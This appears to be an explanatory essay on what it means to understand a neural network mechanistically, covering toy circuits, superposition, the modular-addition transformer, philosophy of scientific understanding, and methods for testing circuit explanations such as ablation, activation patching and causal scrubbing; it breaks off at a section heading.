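# When a neural network counts as mechanistically understood: predicting its behaviour without running it, explaining its errors and verifying its safety

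## Why a network whose every number is known can still be a mystery

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which are set by an automatic procedure called training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the process of studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

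Anyone who has a copy of a trained network can read every number in it and run it as often as they like, yet the companies that build the largest networks say they do not understand them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us". Researchers who describe what is missing tend to name one of three things they cannot do: predict what a network will do without running it, explain its errors, or verify that it is safe.

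### A network small enough to work by hand

Kang's lecture slides, *Deep feedforward networks*, present a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its task is "exclusive or", which means it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both inputs are 0 or both are 1.

The first hidden neuron adds the two inputs. The second adds them and subtracts 1. Each neuron passes its result through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's. For inputs 1 and 1, the neurons produce 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. For inputs 1 and 0, they produce 1 and 0, so the output is 1. For inputs 0 and 0, the second neuron computes −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the output is 0.

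Nine numbers, two of them zero, determine everything this network does. Four multiply the inputs, two multiply the neurons' outputs, and the other three are added, one at each neuron and one at the final output. These numbers are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The values that the neurons produce for a particular input, such as the 2 and the 1 above, are called activations, and they change with the input. Running the network means working through the arithmetic for a given input.

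A person can pick nine weights by hand, but not the billions or trillions in a large language model, so developers start from random values and search. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how the model tries to predict the next word of a text, an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that makes the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, compared the developers to gardeners, who water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that people specify the learning process but not what the model learns from it.

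The small network does have a short explanation. Both hidden neurons receive only the sum of the inputs, so the output depends only on that sum. The output is 0 when the sum is negative, equals the sum between 0 and 1, and equals 2 minus the sum after that. Its graph looks like a tent with its peak at 1. Someone with this description can tell immediately that inputs of 40 and 60 give −98. They can also tell that no pair of inputs will push the output above 1, which no number of trial runs could establish.

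The tent also shows where the network goes wrong. Suppose the inputs are noisy and can take any value from 0 to 1, and the user rounds inputs and outputs to the nearest whole number. If both inputs are 0.4, they round to 0, so the right answer is 0, but the network outputs their sum, 0.8, which rounds to 1. The network makes mistakes only when both inputs round the same way and their sum is between 0.5 and 1.5. If every pair of inputs is equally likely, geometry gives an error rate of exactly one in four. Without the explanation, the user would have to estimate the rate by sampling, which means running the network on randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. An estimate from a hundred draws would typically be off by about four percentage points, and one from ten thousand by a little under half a point.

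### Features, circuits and crowded neurons

Describing larger networks requires terms for their parts. A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network represents. In the small network, for example, the sum is a feature. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues largely established the current use of both terms in *Zoom In* (2020), where they examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads or to cars. The weights leading into the car neuron also made sense, because they make it respond to windows at the top of a patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

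Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that the curve neurons detect curves. For one, they set weights by hand, following their account of how curve detection works, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They conceded that many smaller weights had no known role and that the neurons might, in rare cases, respond to something other than curves.

Many neurons are hard to interpret this way. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them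 stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction (a pattern spread over several neurons) and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

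Features stored in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully active, a reading along its neighbour's direction is about 0.31 instead of zero. Readings along the two far corners are negative, so a ReLU removes them. The remaining interference does little harm as long as two features are seldom active together. Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for overlapping storage, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. This is awkward for anyone worried about rare behaviour, which random sampling is also least likely to find.

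The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a layer could in principle represent many more features than it has neurons. Anthropic decomposed one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, most of which can't be found by examining any single neuron. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks, and researchers still disagree about how much the neurons of large models mix features.

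### A network that adds by turning circles

The best-known successful explanation is of a network that does one narrow task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours, where 70 + 60 makes 130, which goes once round and lands on 17.

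The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in today's language models. It turns each number into a list of 128 values and combines the lists in an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input. It then passes the result through 512 ReLU neurons and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Those sizes imply a little over 225,000 weights. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, where it reached nearly perfect accuracy.

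What they found inside was trigonometry. The network places each number *n* on a circle, at the angle *wn*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k* called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and full turns drop out of their own accord, just as multiples of 113 should. The network stores sines and cosines of the angles, and it combines them according to two school identities:

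cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A third identity gives the score of each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

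One example is 70 + 60 at frequency 14, where each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6 degrees around the circle. The number 70 is at 242.1 degrees, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884. The number 60 is at 156.1 degrees, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. The first identity gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786, and the second gives 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is exactly the angle of 17 on this circle, so 17 scores 1.

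One circle is not enough, though. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to almost a full turn, so the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 at this frequency. The network gets round the problem by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. With equal weight on each, the totals separate clearly:

| Candidate answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
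| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

This explanation could still be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by interfering with the network's computation. Five waves of the predicted form account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the error rose sharply. When they deleted everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent, which suggests the rest was noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

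Their account described what goes into the layer of ReLU neurons and what comes out, but it still didn't explain how neurons that can only add inputs and replace negative results with zero multiply cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for a closely related network that adds modulo 59. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose value is the cosine the network needs. This let them bound the layer's error from the weights, without trying every pair of inputs.

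The five frequencies emerged during training, and nobody chose them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that in simpler two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the random starting values determine which one dominates. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work showing that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same sum. Two networks can therefore compute the same answers in different ways.

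### Having the weights and understanding them

Researchers could inspect all of the addition network's roughly 225,000 weights before anyone noticed the circles. They could also see its complete behaviour, since a computer can run through all 12,769 pairs in moments. Neither the list of weights nor the table of answers made it obvious that the network adds angles; people had to find a way of looking at the weights that made the pattern visible. The choice of method also mattered for networks trained on modular multiplication, which looked messy for years, with every frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to analysing them with a mathematical transform suited to addition. Under the transform suited to multiplication, the same weights are sparse and orderly.

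Failing to understand the addition network would have mattered little, because its full table of answers was available. A language model has no such table. If its vocabulary holds 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of just twenty pieces. The weights determine the model's response to every one, but running the model reveals these responses one at a time, and only for prompts somebody has thought to try.

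Good results on familiar inputs are a poor guide to results on other inputs. Early in its training, the addition network got every training pair right but failed on most others, because it had memorised the answers. It began to generalise only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. For thousands of passes before the jump, its error on training and test pairs hardly changed, but the circles were already forming inside it. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting the five frequencies harmed the network's performance more and more over that period. They could measure this only because they had already worked out the finished algorithm, and they still could not predict when the jump would come.

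Anthropic describes the same gap in language models. It knows exactly what arithmetic a trained network performs but not why that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour, which makes failures hard to diagnose and safety hard to certify. The three tests examined here turn these problems into requirements that an explanation must meet. They have a precedent in how physicists talk about understanding an equation.

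To pass the prediction test, an explanation must predict the network's behaviour without running it, as the tent did when it gave −98 for inputs of 40 and 60. To pass the error test, it must show where the network fails and why. The "exclusive or" network gives wrong answers for certain pairs of inputs that round the same way, because only the sum of the inputs reaches the output. To pass the safety test, an explanation must establish that a precisely specified harmful behaviour never occurs, or occurs less often than a stated bound. The tent would pass if the harm were an output above 1, because the tent never rises above that value.

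## What physicists mean by understanding a system

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, said he understood an equation if he had a way of "figuring out the characteristics of its solution without actually solving it". Richard Feynman quoted him in his *Lectures on Physics* (reproduced on the blog *physics by seat of pants*, 2009) when he warned students against assuming that mastering the equations meant mastering the physics. Today in Science History records another version, in which Dirac speaks of predicting the properties of the solutions.

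In the equation for a cooling cup of coffee, the temperature falls at a rate proportional to the gap between the coffee and the room. A physicist can tell without solving it that coffee at 80 degrees in a room at 20 will cool quickly at first and then more slowly. The coffee will approach 20 degrees whatever temperature it started at, and it will never get colder than the room, because the rate drops to zero as the gap closes. This reasoning applies to every cup, whereas solving the equation numerically for one cup would give only that cup's cooling curve.

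Feynman called physical understanding "unmathematical, imprecise and inexact", though he thought no physicist could do without it. He also said a person might understand an equation in some circumstances but not in others. Both limits matter for neural networks, because their users often want exact answers for every possible input.

### A heated gas

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, far too many to follow. We can still easily predict that heating air in a closed, rigid box will raise its pressure. Temperature measures the molecules' average energy of motion, so heating speeds them up. Faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often, as The Physics Classroom's *Explaining Ideal Gas Behavior* points out, and both effects raise the pressure. Daniel Bernoulli reasoned this way in the eighteenth century, long before anyone could detect a molecule. According to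 Visionlearning's *Physical States and Properties*, he pictured air as tiny spheres pushing a piston upwards as they hit it, and concluded that heating the air would lift the piston higher.

A little algebra gives the size of the effect. Suppose a molecule of mass *m* bounces back and forth at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart. Each hit reverses its motion and gives the wall a kick of 2*mv*. The molecule comes back every 2*L*/*v* seconds, so its average push on the wall is

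2*mv* ÷ (2*L*/*v*) = *mv*²/*L*

One factor of *v* arises because faster molecules hit harder, and the other because they hit more often. Heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin (27 to 327 °C) doubles the molecules' energy, which makes them about 1.41 times as fast. They hit 1.41 times as hard and 1.41 times as often, so the pressure doubles.

The same model shows where the prediction will go wrong. It treats molecules as points that do not interact, so a physicist expects errors when the gas is so dense that the molecules fill much of the box, or so cold that they start to stick together. The model also gives a bound on rare events. If the molecules move independently, the chance of finding all of them in the left half of the box at a given moment is one half raised to the power 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which nobody could establish by watching the box. One simple model of a gas therefore gives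 physicists a prediction, an account of its errors and a bound on a rare event, which are what the three tests require for a network.

### Recognising consequences without exact calculation

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), the philosophers de Regt and Dieks turned this habit of physicists into a general criterion. They call a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without exact calculations, though rough ones are allowed. A qualitatively characteristic consequence is a kind of effect the theory predicts, such as a rise in pressure, rather than a figure in pascals.

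The criterion refers to context because intelligibility depends on who is using the theory. A review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that scientists value different qualities in a theory, and that their skills determine which qualities help them. For example, some physicists need a picture, while others can work from symmetries. By this criterion, the same network, with the same weights, might be opaque to everyone today and intelligible to a later generation with better mathematics.

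De Regt and Dieks describe an oracle that predicts every observation correctly but doesn't show how. They argue that it would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists could not grasp where its predictions came from or develop a feeling for what it implied in a concrete situation. A trained network is this kind of oracle for its own behaviour, since anyone can find out exactly what it will do with an input by running it.

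Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century, regarded understanding as subjective and peripheral to the subject, as Chirimuuta (2020) recounts in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*. For Hempel, explaining an event meant deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. This showed that the event "was to be expected", and he thought it brought understanding only in that sense.

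Neural networks are an awkward case for this view. The arithmetic of a single run deduces the output from the weights and the input. If that were enough, anyone who had a network's weights would already have an explanation of its every output. Hempel could reply that one network's weights are not general laws, but the deduction would be no more enlightening if they were. Dirac's proviso, "without actually solving it", excludes this kind of deduction.

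Hempel had a point about feelings, since people can feel that they understand something and be wrong. One remedy is to measure understanding by what it enables people to do. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes the range and precision of a person's predictions as a measure. The measure is rough because people can often predict how an object will behave without being able to say why, which science requires. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) also defines understanding as an ability, in this case the ability to use a theory to generate predictions, and concludes that the theory need not be true. For example, physicists understand gases better by treating molecules as points, although real molecules aren't points.

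In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli (2015) applied the physicists' criterion to brains. They wrote that even with a brain simulation accurate down to the individual ion channels, they would be reluctant to say they understood how the brain produces behaviour if running the simulation were the only way to predict that behaviour. They took artificial networks as a test case and said that the field lacked both an understanding of them and a suitable benchmark for that understanding.

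### Better predictions from less intelligible models

Chirimuuta examined what happened when neuroscientists began to use artificial networks as models of the brain. One of her cases was devices that read a person's intended arm movement from the motor cortex, so that a computer can move a cursor or a robotic limb. For nearly three decades, researchers did this with a 1986 method called the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less the further the intended movement is from it. The algorithm draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length proportional to how strongly the neuron fires, and adds up the arrows. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires twice as strongly as one that prefers "left", the predicted movement is downwards and about 27 degrees to the left. Anyone can see without calculating that the arrow would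 swing further left if the "left" neuron fired more.

The method wrongly assumes that typical neurons follow a particular tuning curve and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. Other researchers later trained a recurrent neural network (one with feedback loops) to map brain activity directly to movement, and it got users to their targets faster than the leading conventional method. But the researchers could not describe, even roughly, how a neuron's firing related to the speed of the intended movement.

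Chirimuuta found the same trend in vision research. Early models of retinal cells added up the light in one part of the visual field and subtracted the light in another. They predicted the cells' responses to dots and bars fairly well, but did badly with photographs. A convolutional network later learned to predict the responses from 25 minutes of moving images. Even when trained only on random flicker, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, unlike the earlier models.

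From these cases Chirimuuta concludes that accuracy and understanding trade off in this field. The brain's computation is complicated, so a model that closely approximates it will be complicated too, and the older models were intelligible because they left so much out. She expects the trade-off to remain even with better tools for analysing networks. Kästner and Crook (2023), in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, agree that artificial networks are hard to understand but deny that there is any fundamental trade-off. The network that adds by turning circles supports their view, since the trigonometric account of it is both accurate and intelligible. But its task is very simple, and Chirimuuta's argument is weakest for simple tasks.

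Whichever side is right, her cases show that accurate prediction does not guarantee understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that learned to predict the movements of planets from simulated orbits but did not find the laws behind them. Similarly, a network trained to forecast another network's outputs might be very accurate without helping anyone understand that other network. The prediction test therefore makes sense only if the predictions come from an explanation of how the network works.

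### What networks share with a gas

The argument about the heated gas works because of several facts about gases, and networks share only some of them.

Physicists know the rules that molecules follow. Researchers who study neural networks are in an even better position, because people wrote the rules. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers study a piece of mathematics as naturalists study nature, by observing, guessing and experimenting. Their measurements are exact, their experiments repeat perfectly, and they can change any part of the network at any moment. The paper compares them to a physicist who could see every particle in the universe and move atoms at will. But they can't see the network's features directly, so they have to posit them and then look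 for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. This is very close to Dirac's situation, in which the equation is known but nobody can tell what its solutions are like.

Molecules of a gas are also interchangeable, so swapping two of them leaves the pressure unchanged. Swapping the two output weights of the "exclusive or" network makes it return −2 instead of 1 for inputs of 1 and 0. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) raise this objection to a popular hope in neuroscience that the brain has a compact description comparable to temperature and pressure. They write that gas atoms are all alike and quickly lose all trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network similarly carry traces of its training.

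Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas because it is an average over an enormous number of collisions. A network's average error is a comparable quantity and may turn out to be just as predictable. But asking how a language model will respond to one particular prompt is more like asking where one particular molecule will be in an hour, which physicists can't predict. The bound on the probability that all the molecules gather in one half of the box doesn't help with rare behaviour in networks, because it relies on the molecules moving independently, whereas a network's neurons feed into one another and training adjusts them together.

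### Is there a short description to find?

The gas also has a short description, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a capable network does. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and even people who can explain the code to students cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

They illustrate the difference with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three simple rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list of rules for Go, which has around 10<sup>1600</sup> plausible games, assuming perhaps 800 moves with 100 options at each. Authors have long tried to reduce Go to a set of rules in instructional books, largely without success. However many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of useful information.

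Lillicrap and Kording think that most of what a capable network learns cannot be derived from a principle, because it comes from a world full of arbitrary detail. Their example is what people know about balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are associated with children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on the image collection ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not read even the compressed versions.

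Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, meaning that a system has structure if a description of the process behind it is shorter than a record of what it does. A swinging pendulum has structure because an equation and a starting position reproduce every later position. In their view, a network can generalise only if it has learned this kind of structure from its training data, because it could only memorise data with no regularities. Networks that generalise should therefore contain something shorter than a list of their answers. They add that a short description need not be a helpful one. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the text it compresses but unreadable in a text editor.

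These positions conflict less than they seem to. The addition network's 225,000 weights reduce to five frequencies and some trigonometry because modular addition, like tic-tac-toe, has a compact rule. No such rule will reduce a language model's knowledge of balloons. But the model might look up a fact about balloons by a simple procedure that also works for thousands of other facts, and we could understand that procedure without knowing all the facts, just as a reader can understand how an encyclopaedia works without memorising it. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strong against a short account of everything a network does, but much weaker against a short account of one behaviour. They also allow that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

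Even a short description can be impossible for any human to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms. Interpretability depends on such concepts being few or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong version says that people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, and its weak version says they can understand most of it. The idea resembles the universality of computers, any of which can run any other's programs given enough time and memory. A person with enough time, good notes and good software might likewise be able to follow any explanation.

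The conjecture applies to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define. They offer no arguments that the conjecture is true, but they say that convincing evidence against even the weak version should make interpretability researchers reconsider what they work on. The addition network supports optimism a little, but its algorithm was easy to recognise because it uses trigonometry, which schools already teach. Whether a human has to do the understanding is a separate question.

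How much an explanation must capture also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. The rough understanding that Feynman described may be enough for someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, but someone who wants a guarantee needs far more. Theorists who try to predict a network's behaviour without running it have formalised this demand for precision.

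### Understanding training and understanding one network

Lillicrap and Kording concluded that, for now, people understand networks best through the rules that train them. A programme called "learning mechanics" aims to make that understanding mathematical. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe it as a physics of the training process in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They consider tracking individual weights in practical systems nearly hopeless, so they look for laws about coarse quantities, as physicists did with gases.

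One such law meets Dirac's standard. During training, each step moves the weights downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's error. The size of the step depends on a number called the learning rate, *η*. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *s*, at a distance *x* from the lowest point, the slope is *sx*, and one step changes the distance to

*x* − *ηsx* = (1 − *ηs*)*x*

The distance shrinks if *s* is less than 2/*η*, but if *s* is greater, each step jumps across the valley and lands further up the other side. At a learning rate of 0.01 the threshold is 200, and in a valley with a curvature of 250 every step multiplies the distance by −1.5.

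In experiments that Simon and colleagues review, researchers trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using the whole training set at every step. The sharpest curvature rose to about 2/*η* and then hovered there. Later work explained why the curvature levels off and training doesn't blow up. When the weights start to bounce across a valley that is too sharp, the bouncing pushes them towards flatter ground. Researchers can now use the learning rate to predict roughly where the curvature will settle, without training the network. They still can't explain why it rises in realistic networks.

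Learning mechanics also supplies some of the interchangeability that Lillicrap and Kording found missing. If the number of neurons in a layer goes to infinity and the starting weights shrink at the right rate, theorists can describe how the population of neurons evolves without tracking each one. Many theorists believe that real networks approximate these infinite ones, although nobody has proved this or even stated it precisely.

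Other laws still have no explanation. The error of large models falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add data, computing power and weights. Developers rely on these curves, but nobody can derive their steepness from first principles across realistic settings. Physicists similarly used Boyle's law for gases before they could deduce it from the motion of molecules.

These results don't show what a particular network has learned. The curvature settles near 2/*η* in each kind of network in those experiments, but knowing that doesn't help predict which photographs a network will mislabel. Simon and colleagues accept this. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own work to physics, which they consider too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They hope to help by working out when interpretability's assumptions hold, such as the assumption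 that features correspond to directions. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, and they expect their theory to fail in many special cases. That preference is reasonable for a science of training, but the safety test concerns rare behaviour.

The addition network shows how the two kinds of understanding fit together. Mathematicians can explain why training on such a task favours circles, but they could not have predicted from that theory which five frequencies this network would use. Nanda and colleagues had to examine the trained network to find them.

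## How explanations of networks are checked today, and what the checks miss

Researchers look inside a trained network to form a hypothesis about how it works, then mostly test the hypothesis by interfering with the network. Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by deleting frequencies from the addition network. But the field has no agreed procedure. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argues that most studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure, and Barez and colleagues were still calling for a standard in 2026.

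### Removing parts and swapping them

The simplest check is ablation, which means removing a part of the network and seeing how the output changes. In the small "exclusive or" network, for example, one hidden neuron adds the two inputs, and a second is active only when their sum is above 1. The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's. Setting the second neuron to zero changes the output only when both inputs are 1, from 0 to 2.

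Setting a neuron to zero is an arbitrary choice, because later parts of the network may rely on its usual level. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that doing this can push a network far outside its normal range. Many researchers therefore instead use the part's average value over many inputs (mean ablation) or its value on another input (activation patching).

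Suppose a researcher runs the small network on 1 and 1, then on 1 and 0, and records the hidden values each time. The researcher then repeats the first run, overwriting one or both hidden values with those from the second:

| Run on inputs 1 and 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First neuron patched | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second neuron patched | 2 | 0 | 2 |
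| Both patched | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers usually divide the effect of a patch by the total difference between the two runs, which here is 1. The second neuron then scores 200 per cent and the first minus 100 per cent. These scores are calculated correctly, but they can't be read as shares of the difference because the two neurons have opposite effects.

What activation patching shows also depends on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activations from a run on an altered input into a normal run shows which parts of the network the behaviour needs, while copying from the normal run into the altered one shows which parts are enough to restore it. If two parts do the same job, either may be enough to restore the behaviour although neither is needed.

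Even perfect test results can support a wrong explanation. On the four inputs in the network's task, the second neuron is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, as a detector for "both" would be. Someone who describes it that way will correctly predict the result of every ablation and patch among those four inputs. But for inputs of 40 and 60, this explanation gives 100 − 2 × 1 = 98, while the network returns −98.

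### A circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". It scores every possible next word, and the researchers measured how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size means the model rates the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

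They worked backwards from the output through the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change travel only along a chosen route. If the gap shrank a lot, they treated the head as important and looked for the heads that fed into it. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others shift attention away from "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

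Wang and colleagues scored the circuit in three ways. One score, faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. When they replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average, the gap between the scores for the correct and incorrect names was about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the whole model's gap. They left the feed-forward layers in place, although the model cannot do the task when all of these after the first are removed. The circuit therefore accounts for the attention heads but leaves the role of the feed-forward layers unexplained.

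Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. An explanation that omits these backup heads can still look faithful as long as nothing breaks. So for any set of heads *K* in the circuit, removing *K* from the circuit should have about the same result as removing it from the whole model:

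gap(circuit without *K*) ≈ gap(model without *K*)

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small discrepancies, but a search for the worst cases found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the effect the circuit was meant to explain.

Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter in some circumstance. Each of the 26 heads passed, though some contributed only about 1 per cent of the original gap. Other circuits include more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and found that removing 20 per cent of the connections from two of them had little effect.

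These scores can also rank explanations differently. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. It scored better on faithfulness, coming within 0.1 of the full model's gap, while their more complete circuit missed by 0.46.

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers measure it. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including what to put in place of a missing part and whether to remove whole heads or only connections between them. They found that no two of seven earlier studies made the same choices, and that small changes in method often changed the scores significantly. They conclude that a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation method partly defines the task. For example, replacing a part's output with its average over sentences of the same form removes the particular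 names but keeps the information that a name should come next. The GPT-2 circuit therefore helps explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a name at all.

A circuit's score also depends on the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for three small circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, one from sentences about two people, one from sentences about three people, and one from sentences with added filler. All three scored best on the plain two-person sentences and worst on the three-person ones, even the circuit found using three-person sentences.

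### Testing a whole explanation at once

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter check developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where several of the GPT-2 researchers worked. The check relies on the fact that any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant. If that is right, we should be able to replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) without changing the network's output, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is also greater than 3. Anything the researcher considers irrelevant can come from a randomly chosen input.

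Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps together. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, choosing at random among the replacements the explanation allows. If the explanation is correct, the swaps should leave the network's performance unchanged.

Redwood's researchers tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They used a scale on which 100 per cent is the model's normal performance and 0 per cent is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. They proposed that three heads carry the important information, with two checking that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checking that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding details of how the first two heads work gave a score of 88 per cent, and adding details of the third instead gave 84. With both sets of details the score fell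 to 72, as the method exposed more mistakes in the more detailed explanation.

The researchers also tested induction heads, which help predict "B" after "A" if "B" followed "A" earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, a simple account of these heads recovered only 35 per cent of performance. A revised account, which let the heads compare three words at a time and added several other routes for information, recovered 86 per cent.

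A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the test data, the test cannot show which one the network detects. An explanation can also score better by leaving out part of the network. The heads in GPT-2 that push against the right answer reduce performance on sentences where the usual rule works, so ignoring them makes the rest of the circuit look more effective than it is.

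Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later commented on the post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models. He doubted that anyone would, and recommended judging techniques by their performance on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under causal scrubbing, which is consistent with Shlegeris's claim because the addition network is a toy model.

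### Rewriting activations as features

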